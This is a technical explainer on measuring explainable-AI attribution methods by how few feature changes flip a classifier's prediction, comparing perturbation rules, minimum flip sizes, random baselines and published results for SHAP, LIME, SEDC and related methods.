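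The tester can try both directions instead. With access to the model's score, the tester runs the model twice per feature and keeps the direction that moves the score closer to the threshold before going on to the next feature. With only the predicted class, the tester can't tell which direction helped until the prediction flips, and there are $2^k$ combinations of directions for the top $k$ features, or 1,024 for the top ten. Trying both directions can still miss a flip when a feature's effect is non-monotonic, because the value that would flip the prediction may lie between the original value and the shifted one.

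### Draws, values from the other class and searches

A draw replaces the feature's value with that of a randomly chosen person in the training data. It requires no choice of units or direction and works the same way for numbers and categories. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that shuffling columns preserves each feature's distribution but changes the relationships between features. The same is true of draws, so the resulting combination of values may be unlike any real person's.

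The flip rank then depends partly on the random draw. One draw per input can be enough when averaging over thousands of inputs, but a flip rank for one person needs many draws. Using the same draws for every attribution method also helps, because all the methods then end with the same fully changed input.

Another option is to copy values from a record in the other class. If all the values come from one record, the input eventually becomes that record, so the prediction must flip by the last feature. This is guaranteed only if the model predicts the other class for that record, since a record whose true outcome differs may still receive the original prediction. A flip is also not guaranteed if each value comes from a different record. The choice of record matters because the rule favours attributions that give the highest ranks to the features in which the two records differ most.

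A search tries several values across a feature's allowed range and keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards the other class. This doesn't require knowing whether increasing or decreasing the feature moves the score that way. If the values are close enough together, the search doesn't assume a monotonic effect either. If the effect is known to be monotonic, trying the two ends of the range is enough. The range can exclude changes a person could not make, such as becoming younger.

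Searching a wide range of values makes it easy to find one that flips the prediction, so many rankings can get the same low flip rank. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* retains more information by estimating the share of allowed changes to a feature that would produce the desired prediction, rather than whether any of them would.

The table compares the rules. Its last column gives the number of model runs needed to find a flip at rank $k$, not counting the run on the original input.

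| Rule | Scale | Direction | Needs a monotonic effect? | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero must be a sensible reference | Towards zero | No | $k$ |
| Mean or median | The middle of the data must be a sensible reference | Towards the middle | No | $k$ |
| Fixed fraction | Needs a natural zero | Chosen by the tester | Yes | $k$, or $2k$ to try both directions using the score |
| One standard deviation | Treats typical differences as comparable | Chosen by the tester | Yes | $k$, or $2k$ to try both directions using the score |
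| Draw from the data | Uses each feature's own spread | Random | No | Up to $k$ per repeat, for flips by rank $k$ |
| Value from the other class | Uses the gap between two records | Towards the other record | No | $k$ per record, plus runs to find one |
| Search | Needs sensible limits | Found by trying | No, with enough values | $gk$ for $g$ values per feature |

The figure for search assumes that the tester fixes each feature's best value before moving to the next. Searching the top $k$ features jointly takes up to $g^k$ runs. With ten values per feature ($g = 10$), a flip at rank 5 takes 50 runs when features are searched one at a time and up to 100,000 when they are searched jointly.

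### Mixing Boolean and numerical features

Negating a Boolean feature moves it across its full range, so a small shift in a numerical feature can look trivial by comparison. If a share $p$ of people have the value 1, the Boolean feature's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is at most 0.5, so negation changes the feature by at least two standard deviations. The change is about two standard deviations for home ownership at 60% and about ten for a feature that only 1% of people have.

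Suppose the lender's tester negates home ownership and changes income and debt by 25% in the helpful direction. The refused renter needs to gain 1.8 to be approved. Home ownership adds 1.5 to the score, income adds 0.375 and debt adds 0.2. Home ownership provides most of the gain, but income must change too, because home ownership and debt together add only 1.7. The flip rank is therefore 2 if the attribution puts debt last and 3 otherwise. With shifts of 10%, the score is still −0.07 after all three changes, so the decision never flips.

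A rule can also change numerical features more strongly than categorical ones. Hameed and colleagues' "max distance" rule replaces a number with the most distant value available, but a category with a random alternative. On artificial data, this rule reduced the model's performance below that of a model trained on randomly shuffled labels within the first 15% of features changed. Performance did not always fall that far on the census data, probably because most of its features are categorical.

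Draws and values from the other class avoid much of this problem because the same rule applies to every type of feature. Replacing numbers with the median and categories with the most common value is also consistent, but it leaves many Boolean features unchanged.

### An example in which the rule picks the winner

Consider a classifier with three standardised features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It accepts an input when this score is positive:

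$$2a + b + 0.3c - 1.2$$

The input (0.5, 1.5, 0.2) scores 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.06 − 1.2 = 1.36, so the classifier accepts it. The gradient ranks the features by weight as a, b, c. With the mean as the baseline, the SHAP values are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.06, which gives the order b, a, c.

If the rule replaces each feature with its mean, changing b reduces the score by 1.5 and flips the prediction. Changing a reduces it by only 1.0, so the gradient's order, which starts with a, needs a second change. If the rule lowers each feature by one standard deviation, changing a reduces the score by 2 and flips the prediction, while changing b reduces it by only 1. If the rule raises each feature by one standard deviation, the score only increases, so the prediction never flips.

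| Rule | Flip rank for SHAP's order (b, a, c) | Flip rank for the gradient's order (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the mean | 1 | 2 |
| Lower by one standard deviation | 2 | 1 |
| Raise by one standard deviation | Never flips | Never flips |
| Copy from a rejected input at (0.4, −0.5, 0.2) | 1 | 2 |
| Copy from a rejected input at (−0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Search from −3 to 3 | 1 | 1 |

Drawing replacement values from the data slightly favours SHAP's order. If the features are normally distributed, the first change flips the prediction in about 56% of draws when b is changed first and 43% when a is changed first. If replacement values are instead searched for between −5 and 5, even changing c alone can flip the prediction, so every order gets a flip rank of 1.

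The gradient gives the effect of a fixed change in each feature, and SHAP gives the effect of each feature's distance from the average. The choice between the two rules determines which of these effects the test rewards.

### When the baseline matches the rule

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. They study the deletion score, which tracks how quickly the model's output falls as features change in order. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best methods are those that use this product, such as integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input) and occlusion (which removes a feature and measures the effect). Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the feature's weight on average, whatever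 the feature's value, so the plain gradient is among the best methods under that rule. They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

The rule that suits LIME depends on how LIME is configured. In Patel's configuration, its coefficients are slopes per standard deviation, which suits shifting a feature by one standard deviation. Ramon and colleagues' version compares each feature being present with it being set to zero, which suits deletion.

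In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) computed Shapley values for images using several ways of filling in missing regions, then tested each version under four fillings. The version computed with the same filling as the test scored best under three of them and nearly best under the fourth. In one comparison, where higher is better, the matching version scored 0.47, the worst mismatch 0.40, and the best method not based on Shapley values 0.35, so Shapley values did better even without a match.

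Hameed and colleagues varied the attribution's baseline independently of the perturbation rule on tabular data. They measured how much more each attribution's feature order reduced the model's performance than a random order did, averaged over three perturbation rules. For explanations of individual predictions, a baseline of examples from the opposite class scored 0.229, a sample of the training data 0.195, and the median 0.081. The median scored this low even though one of the three rules replaced values with the median. These experiments measured model performance and probabilities, so they show only indirectly how large the advantage would be for flip ranks.

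It can be fair for an attribution method to benefit from changing features by the same rule as the test. Someone who wants to know what would happen to an applicant with an average income should replace income with the average, and a high score is justified for an attribution built around the same question. The advantage is a problem when the tester had no such reason for the rule, or chose it because a favoured method uses it. A better score then shows little more than that the method and the test do similar calculations.

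### Reporting the rule and trying others

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. A flip rank needs similar details about the test:

- the new value for each type of feature, whether the data are standardised, and which dataset supplies the means, standard deviations or draws;
- the size and direction of any shift, and what happens at the limits of the range;
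- which columns change together, how the group gets its place in the ranking, and whether it counts as one change;
- which features the rule cannot change, such as zeros under deletion;
- the number of random repeats, and whether all methods share the same draws;
- the baseline of each attribution method, so that readers can see which ones match the rule.

These details let others repeat the test, but they do not show whether the result depends on the rule. Wickstrøm and colleagues show that changing the rule can easily change which attribution method wins. They scored three methods on handwritten digits by the area under a curve of the model's output, where lower is better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, the plain gradient scored best (20.23) and layer-wise relevance propagation worst (25.19). When they blurred the pixels instead, relevance propagation scored best (19.31).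 On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win by choosing among common settings for the replacement, the number of pixels per step and the scaling of the scores.

They propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient rule, but it takes many more model runs, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable. In the three-feature example, SHAP wins under replacement by the mean, and the gradient wins under a decrease of one standard deviation. Adding replacement by zero and by the median would give SHAP three wins out of four, even though all three replacements are the same rule for symmetric standardised data. A fair set of rules should include ones that work differently, such as one replacement, one shift and one draw.

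Blücher and colleagues propose running the test twice, once with the most important features first and once with the least important first, and using the difference between the results. Across 40 ways of hiding parts of an image, the most-important-first test produced 17 different rankings of the methods, the least-important-first test produced 23, and the combined measure produced 7. The combined measure works less well in the three-feature example, where it still picks a different winner for each rule. When features are replaced by their mean, SHAP's order flips the prediction at the first feature and the reverse order flips it at the third, while the gradient's order flips it at the second feature in both directions. Under the decrease rule, the two methods swap results.

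The winner can also change by chance, because LIME and sampled versions of SHAP give slightly different scores each time. Patel re-ran each method on unchanged inputs and found that, for LIME, this changed the ranking of features more than grouping people's ages into bins did. A tester can likewise repeat each attribution with several random seeds, and count a difference in flip ranks between rules only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, also advise including a random explanation as a control. If an attribution beats the control under only one rule, and its baseline matches that rule, the result should not be used to recommend the attribution for any other rule.

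## The smallest possible number of changes, and the random ranking

A flip rank of 4 is perfect if no three features could have flipped the prediction, and poor if one would have been enough. To judge it, a tester needs to know the lowest rank that any feature order could reach on the same input and the average rank of a random order.

The lowest rank is the minimum flip size, which is the smallest number of features, chosen in any way, whose change flips the prediction. Write $x^{(S)}$ for the input with the features in a set $S$ changed according to the perturbation rule. Then

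$$M(x) = \min\{\,|S| : c(x^{(S)}) \neq c(x)\,\}$$

The minimum flip size $M(x)$ is the size of the smallest set of features that flips the prediction when changed, so no ranking can have a lower flip rank. A ranking that starts with the features of a smallest set has a flip rank equal to $M(x)$. In the five-feature example, negating the features lowers the score by 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the prediction flips once the total drop reaches 4.5. No single feature lowers the score that much, but features 1 and 2 together lower it by 5, so the minimum flip size is 2.

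Researchers who analyse classifiers with formal logic call this number the robustness of a decision. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) defines it for Boolean features as the Hamming distance (the number of differing features) to the closest instance with the opposite label. This equals the minimum flip size when the rule for changing a feature is negation. For features with more than two values, the definition of robustness allows a changed feature to take any other value, so robustness can be lower than the minimum under a fixed rule, but never higher.

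### When sorting reaches the minimum

For simple models, sorting the features is enough to find the minimum. Suppose there are two classes and the score is a sum with one term per feature, $f(x) = b + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. The rule replaces each feature $j$ with a fixed value $r_j$, and the input keeps its class as long as $f(x) > t$. Changing feature $j$ then lowers the score by

$$d_j = g_j(x_j) - g_j(r_j)$$

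whatever else has already changed. Changing a set $S$ lowers the score by the sum of its $d_j$, so the prediction flips exactly when

$$\sum_{j \in S} d_j \geq f(x) - t$$

When the features are sorted by $d_j$, largest first, the top $k$ have the largest sum of any set of $k$ features. So if any set of $k$ features flips the prediction, the top $k$ do too. This holds for $k = M(x)$, so changing the features in this order flips the prediction in the minimum number of changes. For an input on the other side of the threshold, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

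Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use the Boolean version of this argument in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They score each feature as its weight if its value is 1 and minus its weight if its value is 0, then change the features with the largest positive scores first. SHAP also reaches the minimum on an additive model if its baseline is the single point $r$, because its scores then equal the $d_j$.

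The proof fails if the effect of one change depends on the others. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use small models made of ORs and ANDs to show how such interactions affect perturbation tests. Here is a variation on one of them, for four Boolean features and a threshold of 0.5:

$$0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.2\,x_3 + 0.1\,x_4$$

The OR equals 1 if either feature 1 or feature 2 is 1, so deleting only one of them from an input of all ones leaves the score at 1. Sorting features by their individual effects therefore puts features 3 and 4 first. Deleting in that order takes the score to 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and finally 0, so the flip rank is 4, the worst possible. The minimum is 2, because deleting only features 1 and 2 brings the score to 0.3. SHAP with an all-zero baseline achieves this minimum because it averages over feature orders, including those in which one of the pair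 has already been deleted, and gives features 1 and 2 an attribution of 0.35 each.

Sorting can also fail for a purely linear model if it has a separate score for each class. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, construct a case with three classes and the input (1, 1):

| Class | Score | Original | Feature 1 set to zero | Feature 2 set to zero |
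|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | $\sqrt{6}\,x_1$ | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 3 | $\sqrt{5}\,x_1$ | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |

The model predicts class 1. Feature 1 contributes 2 to that class's score and feature 2 contributes 1, so a correct attribution for class 1 ranks feature 1 first. But removing feature 1 lowers the other classes' scores even more, so class 1 stays ahead. Removing feature 2 alone flips the prediction.

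Wang and Wang conclude that such tests should track the predicted score rather than the accuracy. The problem is that the attribution explains only class 1's score, while the prediction depends on class 1's lead over its rivals. The number of classes isn't quite the problem, since the example also works without class 3. With two classes, sorting features by their effect on the lead makes the proof hold again. With more classes, the tester has to repeat the sort for each rival and take the smallest number of changes.

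### Breaking every sufficient set

Rule-based models give another way to find the minimum. A set of features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever happens to the rest. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, give the example of a lender that approves anyone who meets at least one of three conditions:

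- they are over 20 and want the loan for education;
- their credit score is above 700;
- they have more than 50,000 in the bank.

A 30-year-old applies for an education loan with a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000. The smallest sufficient sets are {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}, since each guarantees approval by itself.

A flip has to change at least one feature in every sufficient set, because any set left intact would still guarantee approval. These three sets don't overlap, so at least three features must change. Three are enough, because the lender would refuse the same applicant at age 18 with a credit score of 600 and a balance of 20,000. A flip rank of 3 is therefore the best possible here, although it would be a poor result for an applicant who met only one condition.

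Conversely, if a set of changed features includes at least one feature from every sufficient set, the unchanged features are not sufficient, so some choice of new values must flip the prediction. A fixed replacement rule may not choose those values. If it replaces age with an average of 40, the applicant is still over 20, so flipping the prediction requires changing the purpose instead. If the rule also replaces purpose with the most common one, and that is education, the prediction never flips.

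### Shortest flips in random forests

A random forest predicts by a majority vote of many decision trees, so nobody can read its sufficient sets off a short list of rules. Ji and Darwiche (2026) compute the exact minimum number of feature changes that flips a random forest's prediction in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*.

The method first turns each tree into a logical formula that is true when the tree votes for a given class. It then passes the formulas through a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put two items in order. For true-or-false values, the larger of two items is their OR and the smaller is their AND, so each comparator can output those two formulas. With eight trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class.

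A further conversion puts the result into a form from which they can quickly extract the "complete reason" for any one decision. This is a formula about the input that is both necessary and sufficient for the decision. In their example, a classifier labels a patient called Susan as susceptible to a disease because she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight. The minimum number of changes follows from three rules:

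- breaking a single condition takes one change;
- breaking an AND takes as many changes as its easiest part;
- breaking an OR takes the sum over its parts, because all of them have to fail.

Adding the numbers of changes for the parts of an OR gives the correct total because the conversion ensures that the parts share no features. Flipping Susan's decision takes min(1, 1 + 1) = 1 change, to her age. Flipping the loan decision in the previous example takes min(1, 1) + 1 + 1 = 3 changes.

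The complete reason identifies which features to change but not always which values to change them to. Changing Susan's weight and blood type flips the decision if she becomes normal weight with type O, but not if she becomes underweight with type AB. To list all the shortest flips, Ji and Darwiche therefore use a more detailed formula that also records the values that would preserve the decision.

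They tested this on 19 datasets, with trees at most four levels deep. Here are five of them:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Conversion, seconds per class | Finding all shortest flips, seconds per decision | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 100 | 14 | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| mofn-3-7-10 (all Boolean) | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1.90 |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 3,155 | 3.7 | 1.41 |
| Thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
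| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 | 0.16 | 1.73 |

Most of the computing time goes into the conversion, which is only necessary once per model. It can take most of an hour per class even for a small forest, and the number of trees is a poor predictor of the time. The average minimum was below two features on all 19 datasets, so a flip rank of 4 would usually be far from the best possible on data like these. These minimums were calculated by letting each changed feature take any new value, though, and a fixed rule for choosing the new value might need more changes.

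How hard the minimum is to compute depends on the type of model. For a single decision tree, Barceló and colleagues use a fast method that works up from the leaves, recording at each node the fewest changes that would lead to a different class. For neural networks, they prove the problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Under a fixed rule, small minima can still be easy to find by brute force, trying single features first, then pairs, and so on. A model with 20 features has only 6,195 sets of up to four features to try, though one with 100 features has about 4.1 million.

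### The minimum towards a reference point

*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) uses a similar minimum, the Sparse Explanation Value, to measure how simple a decision is. It is the smallest number of features that must take the values of a fixed reference point, typically the average member of the other class, for the prediction to flip. The Sparse Explanation Value is thus the minimum flip size for this way of changing features, and any ranking tested with the same reference has a flip rank at least that high.

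They picture the possible changes as a cube with one dimension per feature. Each corner takes each feature's value from either the input or the reference, so $p$ features give $2^p$ corners. The Sparse Explanation Value is the length of the shortest walk along the edges from the input to a corner with the other prediction. A flip rank is the length of the walk that results from changing features in the order of one particular ranking until the prediction flips.

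The smallest number of changes depends on the reference. For one applicant in a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, it was 3 with a single average reference and 2 when the reference could move slightly. It was 1 with a version for decision trees that uses every leaf of the other class as a possible reference. That change raised the share of accounts without missed payments from 90% to 100%.

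Distant references tend to give lower values because copying a feature from them changes it more, but the results can be absurd. Sun and colleagues describe a 21-year-old who would get a loan with 15 years of credit history instead of three, which would mean they had started borrowing at six. One of their remedies is to divide the other class into clusters and use the centre of the nearest one as the reference. They also train models to have low Sparse Explanation Values without losing accuracy. A low flip rank on such a model may be due as much to the training as to the attribution.

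### Different scores with the same flip rank

Very different attributions can get the same flip rank. In an earlier paper, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, describe a lender with four rules for approval:

- under 20, borrowing for education;
- over 30, borrowing for real estate, with a credit score above 700;
- a credit score above 700 and more than 300,000 in the bank;
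- over 25, with more than 1,000,000 in the bank.

The lender refuses a 22-year-old who wants a real-estate loan and has a credit score of 0 and a balance of 50,000. No single change would flip the decision, but changing both features in any of four pairs could: age and purpose, age and credit, bank and credit, or age and bank. The paper calls these pairs causes and compares six ways of turning them into importance scores. The responsibility index depends only on the size of the smallest cause that contains a feature. The Holler-Packel index is based on the number of causes that contain it, and the Deegan-Packel index also gives smaller causes more weight. The other three also depend on larger sets. One of these, the Shapley-Shubik index, is the Shapley value for yes-or-no outcomes.

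| Index | Age | Bank | Credit | Purpose | Flip rank with the best new values | Flip rank with fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or never |
| Holler-Packel | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.187 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Banzhaf | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
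| Johnston | 0.437 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.062 | 2 | 2 or 3 |

Five of the indices rank age first, with bank and credit tied for second. Age paired with either one is a cause, so all five indices get a flip rank of 2. The flip test doesn't distinguish them, even though age has half of the total importance under the Johnston index and three eighths under Holler-Packel. The responsibility index gives all four features equal importance, so its flip rank depends on how the tester breaks the tie. It is 3 if purpose and credit come first.

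Each cause uses the best possible new values for its features. Changing age and purpose works only if the applicant becomes younger than 20, while changing age and credit works only if they become older than 30. A fixed rule has only one replacement for age. Suppose it changes age to 40, purpose to education, credit to 720 and the bank balance to 60,000. Then age and credit is the only one of the four pairs that still works. The tie between bank and credit now matters, because the flip rank is 2 if credit comes first and 3 if bank does. If purpose changes before age and credit have both changed, the lender never approves the loan, because the rule for people over 30 applies only to real estate.

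Ties also affected real data. Biradar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from US census data whether people earn more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for 1,000 people. With the best new values, changing one feature was enough to flip the prediction for 98.0% of them, and changing two was enough for everyone. Changing the top two features flipped 99.5% of predictions under the responsibility index, 98.9% under Shapley-Shubik and 79.2% under Holler-Packel.

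The responsibility index's narrow lead was luck. For one 49-year-old, it gave seven features the same score, and the column order broke the tie by putting age and employment first, which together happen to be a cause. Shapley-Shubik ranked capital gains and age highest. Each appears in many causes, but changing only those two doesn't flip the prediction, so Shapley-Shubik's flip rank was 3, while the minimum was 2.

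### What a random order achieves

The chance value is the average flip rank over all orders of the features. The five-feature example has 120 orders, but there is no need to go through them all. Every change lowers the score, so the prediction has flipped by rank $k$ exactly when the first $k$ features lower it by at least 4.5. In a random order, those $k$ features are equally likely to be any set of that size, so one can count sets instead:

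| Features changed | Possible sets | Sets that flip | Share of orders not yet flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 |

An order with a flip rank of 3 has not yet flipped after 0, 1 or 2 changes, so it counts in three rows. Adding up the last column therefore gives the average flip rank:

$$R = 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.0$$

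An attribution with a flip rank of 3 here does no better than chance, even though 3 is only one more than the minimum.

With many features, the tester has to estimate $R$ from a sample of random orders. *Evaluate with the Inverse* warns against the common practice of using just one random order. It proposes comparing a ranking with its reverse instead, which takes only one extra test. The researchers tested this on inputs with nine and ten features by going through every possible order, up to 3,628,800 per input, and scoring each by the model's average output. For the ten-feature inputs, the comparison with the reverse put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original scores did. Matching that level of agreement took more than six random rankings. The average of the results for a ranking and its reverse does not always equal the chance value. It does in the five-feature example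 only because the required drop of 4.5 is exactly half of the total drop of 9.

A random order can also beat an attribution's order. Wang and Wang masked the pixels of photographs and found that, at first, random masking lowered an image classifier's score faster than masking in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights whole regions. They think this is partly because isolated missing pixels disturb the classifier more than a solid patch does. Masking random pixels within Grad-CAM's top region worked better than either. A fair random baseline for images should therefore remove patches shaped like those the attribution removes.

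### A score between chance and the minimum

With both numbers available, one could rescale the flip rank $T$ so that chance scores 0 and the minimum scores 1:

$$\frac{R - T}{R - M}$$

In the five-feature example, a flip rank of 2 scores 1, a rank of 3 scores 0, and a rank of 4 scores −1. Edin and colleagues similarly rescale comprehensiveness, the average fall in the model's output, but they use the worst and best possible orders as the endpoints. Their method would give a flip rank of 3 a score of 0.5 in this example, which looks respectable even though the result is no better than guessing.

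Their experiments show why comparing models requires some rescaling. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They expect flip measures to have the same problem, because a model that relies on fewer features needs fewer changes to flip its prediction. Rescaling often changed which model looked best, but rarely changed the order of attribution methods on the same model.

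For flip ranks, rescaling cannot change the order of two methods on a single input, but it can reverse the order of their averages. Suppose one input has a minimum of 2 and a chance value of 3, and another has a minimum of 5 and a chance value of 25. Method A gets ranks of 2 and 15, and method B gets 3 and 10. B has the better average rank, 6.5 against 8.5. After rescaling, A has the better average, 0.75 against 0.375, because a difference of one rank on the first input now counts as much as a difference of 20 on the second.

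The score becomes unstable when the chance value $R$ is close to the minimum $M$. In the second loan example, with the best new values, the minimum is 2 and a random order averages 2.33, so a flip rank of 2 scores 1 and a flip rank of 3 scores −2. If every order gets the same rank, the score is zero divided by zero, and the tester has to leave the input out. Under the fixed values in that example, two thirds of all orders never flip the prediction, so the chance value depends on how the tester counts failures. Both $M$ and $R$ also change with the perturbation rule, so the score depends on the rule at least as much as the flip rank does.

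Finding the minimum is the main practical obstacle. For their own measure, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. Keeping five orders, the search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. On news articles they had to keep 1,000 orders to get stable results, perhaps because some words matter only when they are removed together. The same problem arises in the OR example, where removing either feature appears to have no effect until the other is gone. A search that misses such a pair overestimates the minimum, and a good ranking can then score above 1.

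## Which attribution methods flip predictions soonest

A program can find a few features that flip a prediction by ranking the features or by searching directly through combinations of them. In 2019, Ramon and colleagues compared a direct search with LIME and SHAP rankings on ten behavioural datasets and three text datasets. Later experiments added tabular data, neural text classifiers and attribution methods that start from counterfactuals. No method flips predictions soonest in all of these experiments.

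### Direct search, LIME and SHAP

Trying every combination of features is impractical for behavioural data. For one person in a film dataset who had watched 34 films, a complete search took almost two hours to find six whose deletion flipped the predicted gender. For another person, who had watched 151 films, the program ran out of memory with more than 20 million combinations to check.

SEDC, an algorithm that Martens and Provost published in 2014, tries far fewer combinations:

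1. Delete each feature on its own and see whether the prediction flips.
2. If it never does, take the feature whose deletion moved the score furthest towards the other class, and try deleting it together with each of the others.
3. Keep extending whichever set has moved the score furthest, until the prediction flips or the search reaches a limit.

For a person with 83 features, SEDC can find a set of three whose deletion flips the prediction in 83 + 82 + 81 = 246 runs of the model. LIME and SHAP each used 5,000 altered copies per person just to rank the features. On a linear model, SEDC always finds a smallest possible set, because the effect of deleting several features is the sum of their individual effects.

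Ramon and colleagues trained a linear and a nonlinear model on each dataset. They used logistic regression and a neural network for behavioural data, and two kinds of support vector machine for text. They explained up to 300 predictions per model. They deleted features by setting them to zero, allowed at most 30 deletions per explanation, and let SEDC extend at most 50 sets.

The comparison also included a "random explainer", which picks features at random but leaves out any whose deletion does not lower the score. This makes it a stronger baseline than a purely random order.

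On the linear models, SEDC, LIME and SHAP had the same median flip rank as each other on every dataset, and these medians were between 1 and 3. The table shows six of the datasets with nonlinear models. "Share flipped" is the percentage of inputs that flipped within the limits.

| Dataset | Average features present | Median: SEDC | LIME | SHAP | Random | Share flipped: SEDC / LIME / SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
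| Flickr | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 29 / 28 / 29 |
| Yahoo Movies | 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 99 / 99 / 100 |
| Facebook | 85 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 70 / 93 / 90 |
| Movielens 1M | 153 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 88 / 95 / 96 |
| Libimseti (dating) | 227 | 2 | 4.2 | 5 | 19 | 77 / 82 / 72 |

SEDC was clearly best on the dating data but clearly worst on Facebook, where it averaged 8.3 features against 3.6 for LIME and 4.1 for SHAP. SEDC is weak on some nonlinear models where, as in the earlier OR example, no single deletion changes the score. It then has to pick a feature at random and may waste many of its 50 extensions. LIME and SHAP delete many features at once when they sample, so they can detect joint effects that SEDC misses.

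The medians make SEDC look better than it is, because they cover only inputs whose predictions every method flipped. They exclude at least 30% of the Facebook inputs, and on most of those SEDC failed and LIME succeeded. On Flickr, all three methods failed on more than 70% of inputs. Each person in that dataset has only about three features, so most predictions probably stayed the same even after every feature was deleted.

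SHAP's main failure was on a fraud dataset. For inputs with more than 12 features, it scored every feature zero, so there was no ranking to test, and only 75% of the nonlinear model's predictions flipped. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 raised the share of flipped predictions to as much as 100%. A sampling method can therefore get a poor flip rank because the tester used too few samples.

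SEDC had a median run time under one second on every dataset, but individual searches took up to 212 seconds. LIME and SHAP never took more than nine seconds. Ramon and colleagues concluded that LIME was the best alternative overall, because its speed and success rate varied least.

That conclusion applied to the tools of 2019, when they knew of only one general search algorithm for such data. By 2023, there were more than 300 methods for generating counterfactuals, according to *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023).

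LIME's small lead over SHAP did not hold in a newer comparison on shipping data. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested six models that predict how a shipment travels. Deleting the top five features flipped 22.5% of predictions with SHAP's ranking, 17.8% with LIME's and 5.2% with a random one. SHAP's lead over LIME is less certain than either method's lead over a random ranking. In twenty replications, deleting the top five features moved the predicted probabilities by 19.3 percentage points with SHAP and 17.9 with LIME, and LIME's figure had a standard deviation of 1.2. More than three quarters of the predictions had not flipped after five deletions, so these results give little evidence about which method has the lower flip rank on most inputs.

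### Counterfactual SHAP

Ordinary SHAP compares everyone with the same background data. Albini and colleagues designed Counterfactual SHAP to compare each person instead with the 100 most similar training examples among those that received the opposite prediction. They measure similarity in quantiles, so moving from the 30th to the 40th percentile counts as 0.1 whether the feature is income or debt. The method also gives each feature a direction, which is "increase" if the 100 neighbours' average is higher than the person's value and "decrease" if it is lower.

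They grade attributions by "counterfactual-ability", a relative of the flip rank. It assumes that a refused applicant changes only the top $k$ features, leaving out any with a negative SHAP value because those already help. The applicant changes them all together, and keeps going until the prediction flips:

$$Q_i(x'_i) = Q_i(x_i) + \lambda\, r_i\, \tau_i$$

Here $Q_i$ turns a feature's value into its quantile, $\tau_i$ is +1 for "increase" and −1 for "decrease", and $r_i$ sets how much of the effort goes into feature $i$. The amount of effort, $\lambda$, grows until the prediction flips. The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would contradict its definition of the directions. In the main experiments $r_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, because nobody knows which changes a given person would find easiest. A variant makes $r_i$ proportional to the SHAP value.

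The cost is the total shift in quantiles, and the score is the negative of the cost. Suppose an applicant is at the 30th percentile for income and the 60th for debt, and shifts both by the same amount. If the decision flips when both reach the 45th percentile, the cost is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Unlike the flip rank, which counts how many features must change by a fixed amount, this score measures how far a fixed number of features must move. If the prediction never flips, the cost is infinite, so the input stays in the comparison and counts against the attribution.

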